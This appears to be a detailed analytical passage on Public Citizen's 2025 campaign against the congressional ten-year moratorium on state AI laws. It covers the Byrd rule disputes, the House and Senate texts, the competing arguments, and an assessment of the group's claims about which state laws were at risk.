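# Public Citizen's 2025 campaign against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

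## What the moratorium would have done

The moratorium on state AI laws was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package that Republicans in the US Congress drafted in the spring of 2025. The version that the House of Representatives passed on May 22 would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing their own laws regulating artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate rewrote the clause in June and voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, so it never became law. Supporters wanted to spare companies from having to follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents objected that Congress was blocking the states' rules without replacing them with its own.

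Public Citizen was one of those opponents. It is a consumer advocacy group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and it lobbies Congress through its Congress Watch division. The group was already following state AI bills when the moratorium appeared. Fortune (2025) used the group's tracker of state laws on deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) in political campaigns to report in mid-May that half the states had such a law. J.B. Branch and Ilana Beller spoke for the group on the moratorium, and Branch wrote its fact sheet on the clause, *Stop AI Preemption*.

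### The budget hook

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state or local law on the same subject. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress often uses preemption to replace many state standards with one national standard. The moratorium set no national standard, and Hung (2026) bases a constitutional objection on this in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, arguing that the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law.

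Passing the moratorium as an ordinary bill would have required 60 Senate votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, limits the time for debate, so a simple majority is enough. But the Senate's Byrd rule, which has no House equivalent, keeps non-budgetary provisions out of reconciliation bills. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), any senator may object to a provision as "extraneous". If the presiding officer agrees, that provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, as many as ending debate on an ordinary bill. The presiding officer acts on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official (Elizabeth MacDonough in 2025), and staff normally review the text with the parliamentarian before it reaches the floor.

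Two of the Byrd rule's six tests mattered most here. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, unless it alters the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects the money. It is also extraneous if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its other purposes. A rough way to tell whether a provision is a real term or condition is to remove it from the bill and see whether the spending estimate changes. Eligibility rules for a benefit usually pass this check, because without them different people would get the money.

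The House version of the moratorium had only a thin connection to the federal budget. Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* gives the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, partly by buying commercial AI, and then imposes the moratorium in subsection (c). Removing subsection (c) would not change that funding. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, thought it strained credulity to call a ten-year bar on state AI laws a necessary condition of a software upgrade. Americans for Tax Reform, which supported a moratorium, conceded in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* that the House version was unlikely to survive the parliamentarian's review.

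### The House text

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the text on May 11. The committee approved it 29–24 on May 14, after voting down an amendment by its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, to remove the moratorium. The House passed the whole package 215–214 on May 22.

The wording changed before the House vote. The committee's version covered any state law "regulating" AI. The version the House passed covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it included the House Rules Committee's new exemption for criminal penalties. An Energy and Commerce spokesperson told IAPP, for *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, that the changes followed consultation with consumer protection groups and mattered for enforcing laws against child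 sexual abuse material. The Washington Examiner quoted the older wording after the House vote, in *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, and Hung was still quoting it in 2026.

The passed text would have restricted the enforcement of state AI laws. Legislatures could still have passed new ones, and existing ones would have stayed on the books. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this point in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but doubted that many states would pass laws they could not enforce.

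The moratorium defined AI broadly. The drafters took their basic definition from a 2020 statute, which describes AI as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. They added three further terms.

The moratorium defined an AI model as a software component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI, so a hospital's scheduling program with one machine-learning component would qualify. An automated decision system could use statistical modeling or data analytics without any AI, so long as it produced an output such as a score, classification or recommendation meant to "materially influence or replace" a person's decision. A credit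 score from a decades-old regression formula fits that description. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) wrote that the definitions could extend to social media algorithms.

The moratorium did not define "entered into interstate commerce", and readers disagreed about how much the phrase narrowed its scope. New Hampshire, for instance, forbids its own agencies to use AI to manipulate or surveil the public. Haykel thought that law would probably survive because it governs the state's conduct, not a product in commerce. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block such laws wherever an agency buys its AI on the open market, as most do.

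Then come the exemptions. A state could still enforce a law that met these conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so as to ease AI adoption;
- it imposes no substantive requirement on AI (the text lists design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and taxes, among others) unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same manner; and
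- it imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

Separately, a state could enforce any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

The conditions in that list are joined by "and", so the bill, read literally, exempted only laws that met all three. A state civil rights act would fail the first, because no legislature passed one to speed up the adoption of AI. Haykel instead treats laws that ease AI adoption and generally applicable laws as two separate exemptions, which is surely how most people understood the bill.

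There are reasonable arguments against the literal reading. It would give the words about generally applicable laws almost no effect, a result courts try to avoid. A judge might also have found that a civil rights act does not "regulate" AI. Still, the exemption that mattered most to ordinary consumer and civil rights law depended on a court being willing to depart from the literal meaning of a conjunction.

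### Utah's disclosure law under the House text

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which a Republican state senator sponsored, took effect on May 1, 2024. Cantwell says it requires certain businesses to tell consumers that they are interacting with generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech), and all other businesses to disclose their use of it when a consumer asks. It also set up a state office of AI policy. Haykel adds that the Act establishes civil liability for AI-related violations of consumer protection law.

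If a Salt Lake City business answered customers through a chatbot licensed from a California company and failed to make the required disclosure, could Utah act under the moratorium?

The disclosure duty is a state law, so it fits the opening words of the moratorium. The chatbot is a tool that runs on AI, which makes it an AI system. A product that a firm in one state licenses to a firm in another is about as clear a case of entering interstate commerce as any. It is a little less clear that Utah is "regulating" the chatbot, because the duty falls on the business that uses it. But "otherwise regulating" is a broad phrase, and Haykel takes it to cover disclosure duties. So the ban applies unless an exemption lifts it.

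None of the moratorium's exceptions covers the Act's requirement that a business disclose its chatbot. The requirement removes no legal obstacle to AI and streamlines no permit. It is substantive, and the moratorium explicitly lists civil liability among the things it forbids. The duty does not come from federal law or from a generally applicable law, since it arises only with generative AI. The Act does not require the same notice from a business that uses an old recorded phone menu. Because the other conditions are not met, the condition about fees is irrelevant. The exemption for criminal penalties does not apply either, because the liability that Haykel describes is civil.

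Haykel rates the Act "likely" to be voided, which is right in practice but slightly too strong as a legal claim, because the Act would have stayed in Utah's code. The AI office could presumably have kept operating, but the state could not have brought a case over a missing disclosure until 2035. If the chatbot had also given a customer false information about a refund, Utah might have been able to use its ordinary consumer fraud law, provided that a court read that "and" generously.

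### The Senate's version

On June 5 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a replacement. The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the moratorium, printed the text in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). Cruz moved the moratorium into the statute governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, which provides $42.45 billion in federal grants to states for internet access. The new text added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend program money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband. In return, states had to certify that they were complying with the moratorium, and the Commerce Department could not obligate BEAD money to any state that wasn't complying. The department could also deobligate grants, taking back money it had already committed.

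The revised version fit the Byrd rule much better. *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), written by lawyers at the firm Covington for Inside Global Tech, interprets the change as a response to the weakness of the House version, since a rule about which states may receive a grant looks much more like a term of spending than a flat ban does.

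The flat ban remained, however. The new subsection (q) kept the House's operative sentence almost word for word but replaced "State" with "eligible entity", the broadband statute's term for a state or territory. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, argued that a court would probably read this as a prohibition that private companies could invoke. They pointed to the Airline Deregulation Act, where similar language has let private parties sue to stop states from enforcing their laws. On that reading, the business in the Utah example could have raised the moratorium as a defense and had the state's case thrown out, whatever the Commerce Department did about the grant. Arnold and Bullock thought this also broke the Byrd rule, because a third party's legal right is not part of the bargain between Washington and a state. As a simple fix, they suggested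 making loss of the new money the only penalty.

The Senate's June 5 text also changed the exemptions, narrowing them in one respect and broadening them in another. It removed the exemption for criminal penalties. A state law making it a crime to circulate AI-generated sexual images of a real person was safe under the House text, but under the Senate text it would have had to qualify as a generally applicable law, which is hard for a law that singles out AI. Cantwell's summary of both versions states that criminal laws would survive, but that was true only of the House version. The Senate text also stopped requiring generally applicable laws to treat AI and comparable systems in the same manner, and it named "a body of common law" as an example of such a law, which gave ordinary negligence suits firmer protection. Utah's disclosure duty would not have qualified under either version.

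### The parliamentarian's rulings

Senate Democrats announced on June 21 that MacDonough had found the Senate version compatible with the Byrd rule. This meant it needed only a simple majority instead of 60 votes, as Marx (2025) noted in *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium*.

The approval held for only a few days because of a dispute over which money was at stake. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the additional $500 million, while Democrats and other readers of the text thought it could apply to the entire program. Cruz published updated language, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* presented as an "optional $500 million state AI program" that would not affect a state's "tech-neutral laws", such as those on consumer protection. By June 25, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI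 Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), the moratorium had also become "voluntary" and a "temporary pause".

MacDonough still had doubts. Cruz and Cantwell met with her that Wednesday night, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that MacDonough was worried about whether the provision complied with the rules and, as far as Cantwell understood, wanted it rewritten, The Hill reported in *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*.

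The second ruling, on Friday, June 27, allowed the moratorium to stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to a Democrats' release quoted in Axios's *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The June 5 text already included that sum, and the ruling limited the condition to it. Divided evenly among fifty states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, which a legislature that cared about its AI laws could have turned down. The full BEAD program, divided the same way, comes to about $850 million each.

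The bill's wording probably never matched the ruling. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on June 29 to shorten the moratorium to five years and conditionally exempt some state laws. On the afternoon of June 30, Arnold and Bullock still considered both of their objections, about existing grants and private lawsuits, relevant to the latest text.

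## Public Citizen's arguments and the replies to them

Public Citizen made most of its case against the moratorium in about ten days. J.B. Branch condemned the moratorium in a Public Citizen press statement, *GOP Plan to Prevent AI Regulation Is Unhinged, Dangerous*, the week of the committee vote. Branch and Beller (2025) published an article, *Buried in Congress’s Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight*, on May 16. The longest version of the case is Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, which Branch wrote for a House subcommittee hearing on May 21.

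The most detailed replies came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school; and Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation. Castro's center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose supporters include corporations.

On May 9, before the House text appeared, Frazier and Thierer (2025) urged Congress in *1,000 AI Bills* to replace state AI rules with a national standard or, if that proved too hard, to declare a "learning period moratorium". The moratorium would give new products room to develop while lawmakers studied which rules AI needed. Congress had done something similar in 1998, when it stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. But the pause they described applied to new regulations and left existing laws in force. The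 House moratorium went well beyond this proposal by also blocking AI laws that states had already passed.

### The vacuum and the promise to act later

Public Citizen's central argument was that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing their AI laws when Congress had no law ready to replace them. Branch and Beller concluded that AI companies would face no lawsuits, local investigations or transparency rules for ten years.

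Frazier and Thierer (2025) replied in June, in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, that the moratorium would leave a great deal of law in place, including all federal law and any state laws on fraud, discrimination, defective products and negligence that did not single out AI. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden: "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books."

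Frazier and Thierer have the stronger argument on lawsuits. Even if courts had read the exemptions literally and blocked state civil rights laws, people could still have sued under federal ones. But courts usually find liability for discrimination only after it has happened, and mainly against the employer or landlord, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Colorado's AI Act instead requires developers to document their systems and take reasonable care in advance. The moratorium would have left a gap in these requirements and in disclosure duties like Utah's, though one much smaller than a legal vacuum.

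The two sides also disagree about the precedents. Frazier and Thierer point out that Congress created no new regime when it restricted state telecommunications rules in 1996 and internet taxes in 1998. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at technologies from nuclear power to genetically modified food and found that Congress does not typically override state law without a federal replacement. The 1990s examples are weaker precedents than they seem, because the telecommunications law left a federal regulator in charge and the tax law dealt only with taxes.

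Public Citizen's second argument is that supporters' promise of a later federal replacement for state laws was worthless, given Congress's record. Guthrie had suggested in committee that Congress would "get to" a national standard. The Senate had held AI forums and a House task force had made recommendations, but by Branch and Beller's count, Congress's only major technology law in recent years was the Take It Down Act, which bans sharing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Kids Online Safety Act had passed the Senate easily but never received a House vote. Congress had also waited to regulate social media, and Branch and Beller wrote that much of the harm to privacy and teenagers' mental health was done by the time states stepped in.

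Castro (2025) reversed this argument in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, claiming that Congress has not acted partly because advocates of strict rules can always take their proposals to the most sympathetic state legislature. Castro argued that preemption would force those advocates to negotiate in Congress.

That would have given only one side a reason to negotiate. The companies would have had little reason to join them, since they would already have secured ten years free of state AI rules. In Fu and Phillips-Robins's account, pressure from the states makes an industry ask for federal rules. Food manufacturers lobbied for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s because many states were considering their own. Carmakers called for national emissions standards only after New York and Pennsylvania looked ready to follow California.

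Supporters were still asking for a pause in January 2026, when Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) proposed temporary preemption while Congress wrote a national framework. Congress still had no framework in August, according to Fortune's *Congress Needs an AI Framework Now* (2026), because lawmakers were fighting over whether states should be able to legislate on AI. This fits Public Citizen's prediction, but the moratorium never took effect, so it could not have changed anyone's incentives.

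### The patchwork

The moratorium's supporters complained mainly about the "patchwork" of differing state laws. Branch and Beller answered that this did not justify a moratorium, because businesses already cope with state differences in product safety, data breach notices and labor rights, and US AI companies were thriving under the laws states had passed. Branch gave the subcommittee valuations as evidence that the companies were thriving, including $300 billion for OpenAI, $61.5 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for Scale AI.

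The valuations are poor evidence. In the footnoted version of the statement, Public Citizen (2025) cites a news report that Scale AI was only seeking a valuation as high as $25 billion. More importantly, Colorado's AI Act, the broadest of the state laws, had not yet taken effect, so no company could have been thriving under it. The success of a few very large companies also shows little about startups, which the moratorium's supporters were most worried about.

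Frazier and Thierer had counted 1,000 AI bills in just over four months of 2025, the vast majority of them in state legislatures. New York's proposed RAISE Act would have required AI labs to have an annual outside inspection. If a handful of states copied it, a lab might need several auditors, each measuring something different. Phrases like "reasonable care" could come to mean different things in Colorado and New York. Large companies can absorb the expense of complying more easily than small ones. Even Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI act, warned that a patchwork of state laws would deter competition. Frazier and Thierer think the Constitution's Commerce Clause makes regulating AI a job for Congress, because AI services cross state lines.

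Most bills fail, though, so the number introduced is a far better measure of how much legislation companies had to monitor than of how much they had to obey. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), which favors preemption, cites a count of about 100 AI measures that 38 states passed in 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins break down the 107 laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states barred people from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the remaining laws only set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado imposed extensive duties on developers. They concluded that the feared chaos had not materialized by September 2025, though bills in New York, California and Nebraska might still bring it about.

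### China

Supporters of the moratorium also warned that state regulation would let China overtake the United States. Branch and Beller replied that the US was already leading while states regulated, and that there was no evidence that consumer protection and global leadership were incompatible. They argued that Americans should therefore not give up consumer protection to secure global leadership.

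Castro's reply, in *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws* (2025), is that China has a national strategy that aligns government, industry and research, while American companies face the prospect of different rules in each state for testing, deploying and labeling the same model. After the Senate voted to remove the moratorium, Castro, in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), called the vote a major setback for US leadership.

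Neither side provided any measurements. Branch cited a magazine essay against the idea of an AI arms race as the source for saying that evidence was lacking, and Castro did not estimate how much compliance slows American labs. Castro concedes that China also regulates AI, but without conflicting rules. If that consistency is the advantage, the American equivalent would be a national AI law, possibly a strict one, rather than the moratorium. Such a law might also slow labs down. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse two national regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, of holding back innovation.

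### Federalism

Public Citizen argued that the moratorium violated its sponsors' own federalist principles. Republicans in Congress usually defend the right of states to decide such matters for themselves, and state lawmakers from both parties had voted for the AI laws. In many states, the votes on deepfake laws were unanimous. The premise of cross-party support is sound. According to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*, 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, wrote to Congress against the moratorium.

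Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, replied in committee that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). Castro added that when a state experiments with its schools, it bears the results itself, but when it dictates the design of a model that companies sell nationwide, people in other states bear them too. A law's popularity in the state that passed it does not address its effects on people elsewhere.

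Congress's power is a little less secure than Obernolte implied. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private actors there. Even if Congress did have the power, it would still have had to decide which matters were national. Castro argues that states should regulate some uses of AI but not its development, just as they make cyclists wear helmets but don't regulate how manufacturers build bicycles. Fu and Phillips-Robins similarly would leave mortgage software and self-driving cars to the states and large general-purpose models to the federal government.

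The moratorium did not make that distinction. It would have covered both state rules on how insurers use AI and state rules on how labs train it. In May, Castro had said it was appropriate for states to legislate on AI in public education, local government and election communications, but the House text exempted none of these subjects. The federalism argument is much stronger against the moratorium than against preemption in general.

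### The budget bill

In the fact sheet, Branch also argued that Congress should remove the moratorium because it did not belong in budget legislation.

Obernolte replied that the moratorium was a "necessary term and condition" of the $500 million for federal computer systems. Castro (2025) gave the economic argument for this in *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US*. AI is expensive to develop but cheap to provide to one more customer, so state rules that shrink a company's market raise its average cost per customer. Federal agencies that buy commercial AI then pay more or get less. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses cancer detection tools from companies in California and Colorado.

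This argument is stronger than it first appears, but it would also justify suspending state wage laws and taxes in a budget bill, since they too raise the price of what the federal government buys, and few people would accept that. Cruz's later rewrite eased the procedural problem but did not address Branch and Beller's wider complaint that House Republicans had buried a major policy in budgetary language.

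### The gift to Big Tech

In the first press statement, Branch called the moratorium a "gift-wrapped favor to Big Tech". By June 30, Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) was calling it a "Big Tech immunity bill". Public Citizen argued that the largest companies were the real beneficiaries, because state laws were starting to hold them accountable and the moratorium would lift that burden while giving the public nothing in return.

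Castro agrees that big companies would gain from the moratorium but argues that small ones would gain more, because Google can hire hundreds of lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules and a startup cannot. The moratorium could help small companies most and still be worth a great deal to Google.

There is good evidence that the large companies wanted the moratorium. It was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes a seven-figure advertising campaign for the moratorium by American Edge, a group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars. But the industry was split over the effort, according to a Financial Times report summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze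 on State AI Rules*.

Public Citizen later tried to measure the industry's influence. In November 2025, Republicans were trying to add preemption to a defense bill, and the White House was preparing an executive order against state AI laws. That month, *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025) tallied $1.127 billion in spending by the technology sector, using inauguration records, news reports of pledges, and data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics.

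| What Claypool counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Political spending by tech executives and investors, 2024 election cycle and 2025 | $764.5 million |
| Federal lobbying by electronics and internet companies, first three quarters of 2025 | $314 million |
| Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom | $48.6 million |

Although the total is a fair measure of how much money the sector puts into politics, it does not show what anyone spent on the moratorium. Elon Musk accounts for 46 percent of the political spending, and Claypool links none of Musk's money to state AI laws. About $103 million came from donors whom Claypool classes as Democratic. The lobbying figure covers every subject the companies raised with the government. Of the ballroom money, $22 million came from Google's settlement of a lawsuit that Trump brought.

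Public Citizen's summaries were less precise than the report. The title of its *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks* (2025) implies that the money caused the attacks, which Claypool's tables cannot establish. *From Principles to Policy* (Branch, 2025), congressional testimony given that December, attributed the $764.5 million to tech companies, though nearly all of it came from individuals. If the money was meant to buy the moratorium, it failed, since 99 senators voted against the measure.

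In the second study, *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted lobbyists by searching federal lobbying disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms. They found that 3,570 lobbyists reported working on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists that OpenSecrets counted, up from 11 percent in 2022. Because one lobbyist may work for many clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

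So members of Congress who heard from lobbyists about AI in 2025 were mostly hearing from business. But Tanglis and O'Grady counted any lobbyist whose filings mentioned AI even once in a year, and they acknowledge that these lobbyists work on many other issues. They also warn that keyword searches miss some relevant lobbying. More importantly for the moratorium, they did not record which provision a lobbyist worked on or which side the client took. A union lobbyist who opposed the moratorium would count the same as a Meta lobbyist who supported it. Their claim that the surge in lobbying "effectively throttled" federal regulation therefore goes beyond their data.

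### A federal floor

Public Citizen's alternative to the moratorium was a federal floor, meaning national minimum rules that states may exceed. In the May statement, it asked Congress to require labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, ban surveillance-based advertising, prohibit algorithmic discrimination in housing and employment, protect workers' right to bargain over automation, and require independent audits. A floor would answer the vacuum argument because it would protect residents of states with no AI laws without reducing protection for residents of Colorado.

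The group kept to this position when a fuller federal proposal arrived. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on developing AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) again objected that the federal safeguards did not yet exist. The group also signed a joint letter that month asking for "a strong federal floor" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2026). The letter left some room for a bargain, since it opposed removing state laws only until Congress offered far stronger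 protections in each area.

A federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. A company could obey every federal rule and still have to check fifty state codes for stricter ones. If a developer sold one version of a model nationwide, the strictest state would in effect set the national rule, and Castro objects that no state has to weigh the burden its rules place on the rest of the country. A high enough floor might give states less reason to add stricter rules, but they still could. Congress settled the dispute over nutrition labels by writing tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. The same arrangement for AI would have ended the patchwork and kept a role for state attorneys general in enforcement, but states would have lost the freedom to go further, which Public Citizen wanted them to keep.

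## Checking Public Citizen's claims about the laws and money at risk

How much the states stood to lose depended on which state laws the moratorium would have blocked and how much federal money states would have risked by enforcing them anyway. Public Citizen made confident claims about both in June 2025. At the end of the month, it also dismissed the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, which exempted some state laws on certain conditions, as no improvement.

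### The list of 200 laws

After Cruz released the Senate version, Public Citizen published a "preliminary analysis", a spreadsheet of about 200 state laws. The announcement, *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium*, described the laws as protections that "would be voided". In it, the group did not explain how it had chosen the laws or say whether anyone had checked each one against the exemptions. It cautioned that the list was not exhaustive, but did not warn that it might include laws the moratorium would not void.

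The total is plausible as a count of state laws that deal with AI, but less plausible as a count of laws the moratorium would have stopped. Fu and Phillips-Robins counted 107 AI laws for 2024, and the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted more than 75 new measures in 2025 by late June, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). But most of the AI bills states enacted in 2025 concerned the government's own use of AI or state investment, not duties on industry, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025). Public Citizen may have left out many of those and included older laws, but at least one of its main examples is a law on government use.

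Some press coverage omitted the word "preliminary". The day after the Senate vote, Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported, citing Public Citizen, that the moratorium "would have blocked at least 200 automation-related laws", from deepfake bans to rules on self-driving cars. By then the moratorium had shrunk to five years and gained new exemptions. Another article, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, described the spreadsheet more carefully, as a database of laws that "could be affected".

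Supporters of the moratorium made a larger counting error. In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, Thierer wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but these were bills. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 1,065 such bills in 2025 and noted that very few became law.

The best check on Public Citizen's examples is Haykel's June 6 paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group also opposed the moratorium, so it had little reason to understate the damage. Lima-Strong (2025), in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium*, lists Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network among the group's funders. Haykel rated 16 state laws and found that the moratorium would likely void six and probably spare two. It might void the other eight, depending on how a court read the text. Haykel chose the laws as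 illustrations, so the ratings don't show what share of Public Citizen's 200 laws the moratorium would void.

| Public Citizen's example | What Public Citizen said would happen | Haykel's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI Policy Act | "invalidated" | Likely voided |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | "voided" | Possibly voided |
| Kentucky's law on disclosing government use of AI | "blocked" | Not rated |
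| North Dakota's law on health insurance decisions | "preempted" | Not rated |
| State bans on deepfake pornography | "all gone" | Not rated; a Virginia law on deepfakes used for fraud or defamation, possibly voided in part |

The two groups agree about Utah's Act and most laws that put duties directly on AI companies or employers who use AI. For example, Haykel expected the moratorium to void Colorado's AI Act and California's requirement that developers publish information about their training data.

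The moratorium's effect on Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to judge. The 2024 law, whose name stands for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security, prohibits people from using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. It amended an existing Tennessee law on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. Haykel thought the outcome would depend on whether a court examined only the 2024 amendment, which is about AI, or the whole statute, which is not. Tennessee could have argued that it had only closed a loophole in an old law. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) quoted Cruz as saying that the text "does not impact in any way" the Act. Neither he nor Public Citizen, which said the moratorium would void the Act, had a good basis for their claim.

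Haykel applied this reasoning unevenly. Illinois also amended an older general law, its Human Rights Act, to cover employers' use of AI, and Haykel rated that amendment likely to be voided without discussing the same defense. One possible reason is that Illinois also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI but has no equivalent requirement for other tools. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and no court ever interpreted the moratorium's text.

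Public Citizen described North Dakota's law as a "first-in-the-nation AI healthcare law". It concerns prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before paying for some treatments. Government Technology's *North Dakota Law Expected to Curb AI Influence in Health Care* also presented it as a check on AI. But the law's section on who may refuse a request doesn't mention AI. It requires a licensed physician or pharmacist with relevant experience to make the decision, which rules out an untrained clerk as well as an algorithm. That looks like a generally applicable law, so the state would have had a good case for continuing to enforce it under the moratorium. An insurer could have replied that the rule still restricts automated decision systems by stopping them from issuing refusals.

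Kentucky's law requires the government to disclose when it uses AI in decisions that affect a person's life. Haykel rated New Hampshire's similar limits on its own agencies unlikely to be voided, and gave the same rating to a California law on state agencies' use of generative AI. Haykel rated Maine's restriction on facial surveillance by public officials "possible" because it also bars agreements with outside parties. Cantwell's broader reading of "interstate commerce" would support Public Citizen, but by saying "blocked," Public Citizen treats a disputed reading as settled. Branch's *Stop AI Preemption Fact Sheet* did the same with rules on police use of drones and robots.

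The House text exempted criminal penalties, so criminal bans on deepfake pornography were safe under it. Public Citizen was writing about the Senate text, which dropped that exemption. Its warning was more reasonable there, but "all gone" still overstated the risk. A state that had added AI-generated images to an older ban on sharing intimate pictures could have made Tennessee's argument about closing a loophole. Haykel also thought a court might distinguish between regulating AI and regulating what people produce with it, which would have helped deepfake laws generally.

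Public Citizen made a plainer mistake about New York by describing a bill as law. Branch and Beller's May 16 article listed a New York "AI Bill of Rights" as a state law, and Public Citizen told the House subcommittee that New York "has adopted" it. The Assembly's first version died at the end of 2024, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08129* (2023), and LegiScan's *NY S08209* (2024) shows that the Senate version never left committee. Assembly members reintroduced the bill in January 2025 as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), and it was in committee when Public Citizen made its claim. Smith & Moses' *Enacts the New York artificial intelligence bill of rights* also lists it as a bill in committee.

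The spreadsheet is best read as a list of laws that companies might have challenged under the moratorium. The phrase "would be voided" was close to accurate for laws that put duties specifically on AI, such as Utah's, but not for the whole list.

### The $42.45 billion

Public Citizen's first statement on the broadband provision, *Attempt to Tie Broadband Funding to AI Deregulation is Undemocratic and Cruel*, presented it as a choice between broadband money and a state's AI laws. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that declining the money would not have saved a state's laws, because the June 5 text still contained the flat ban.

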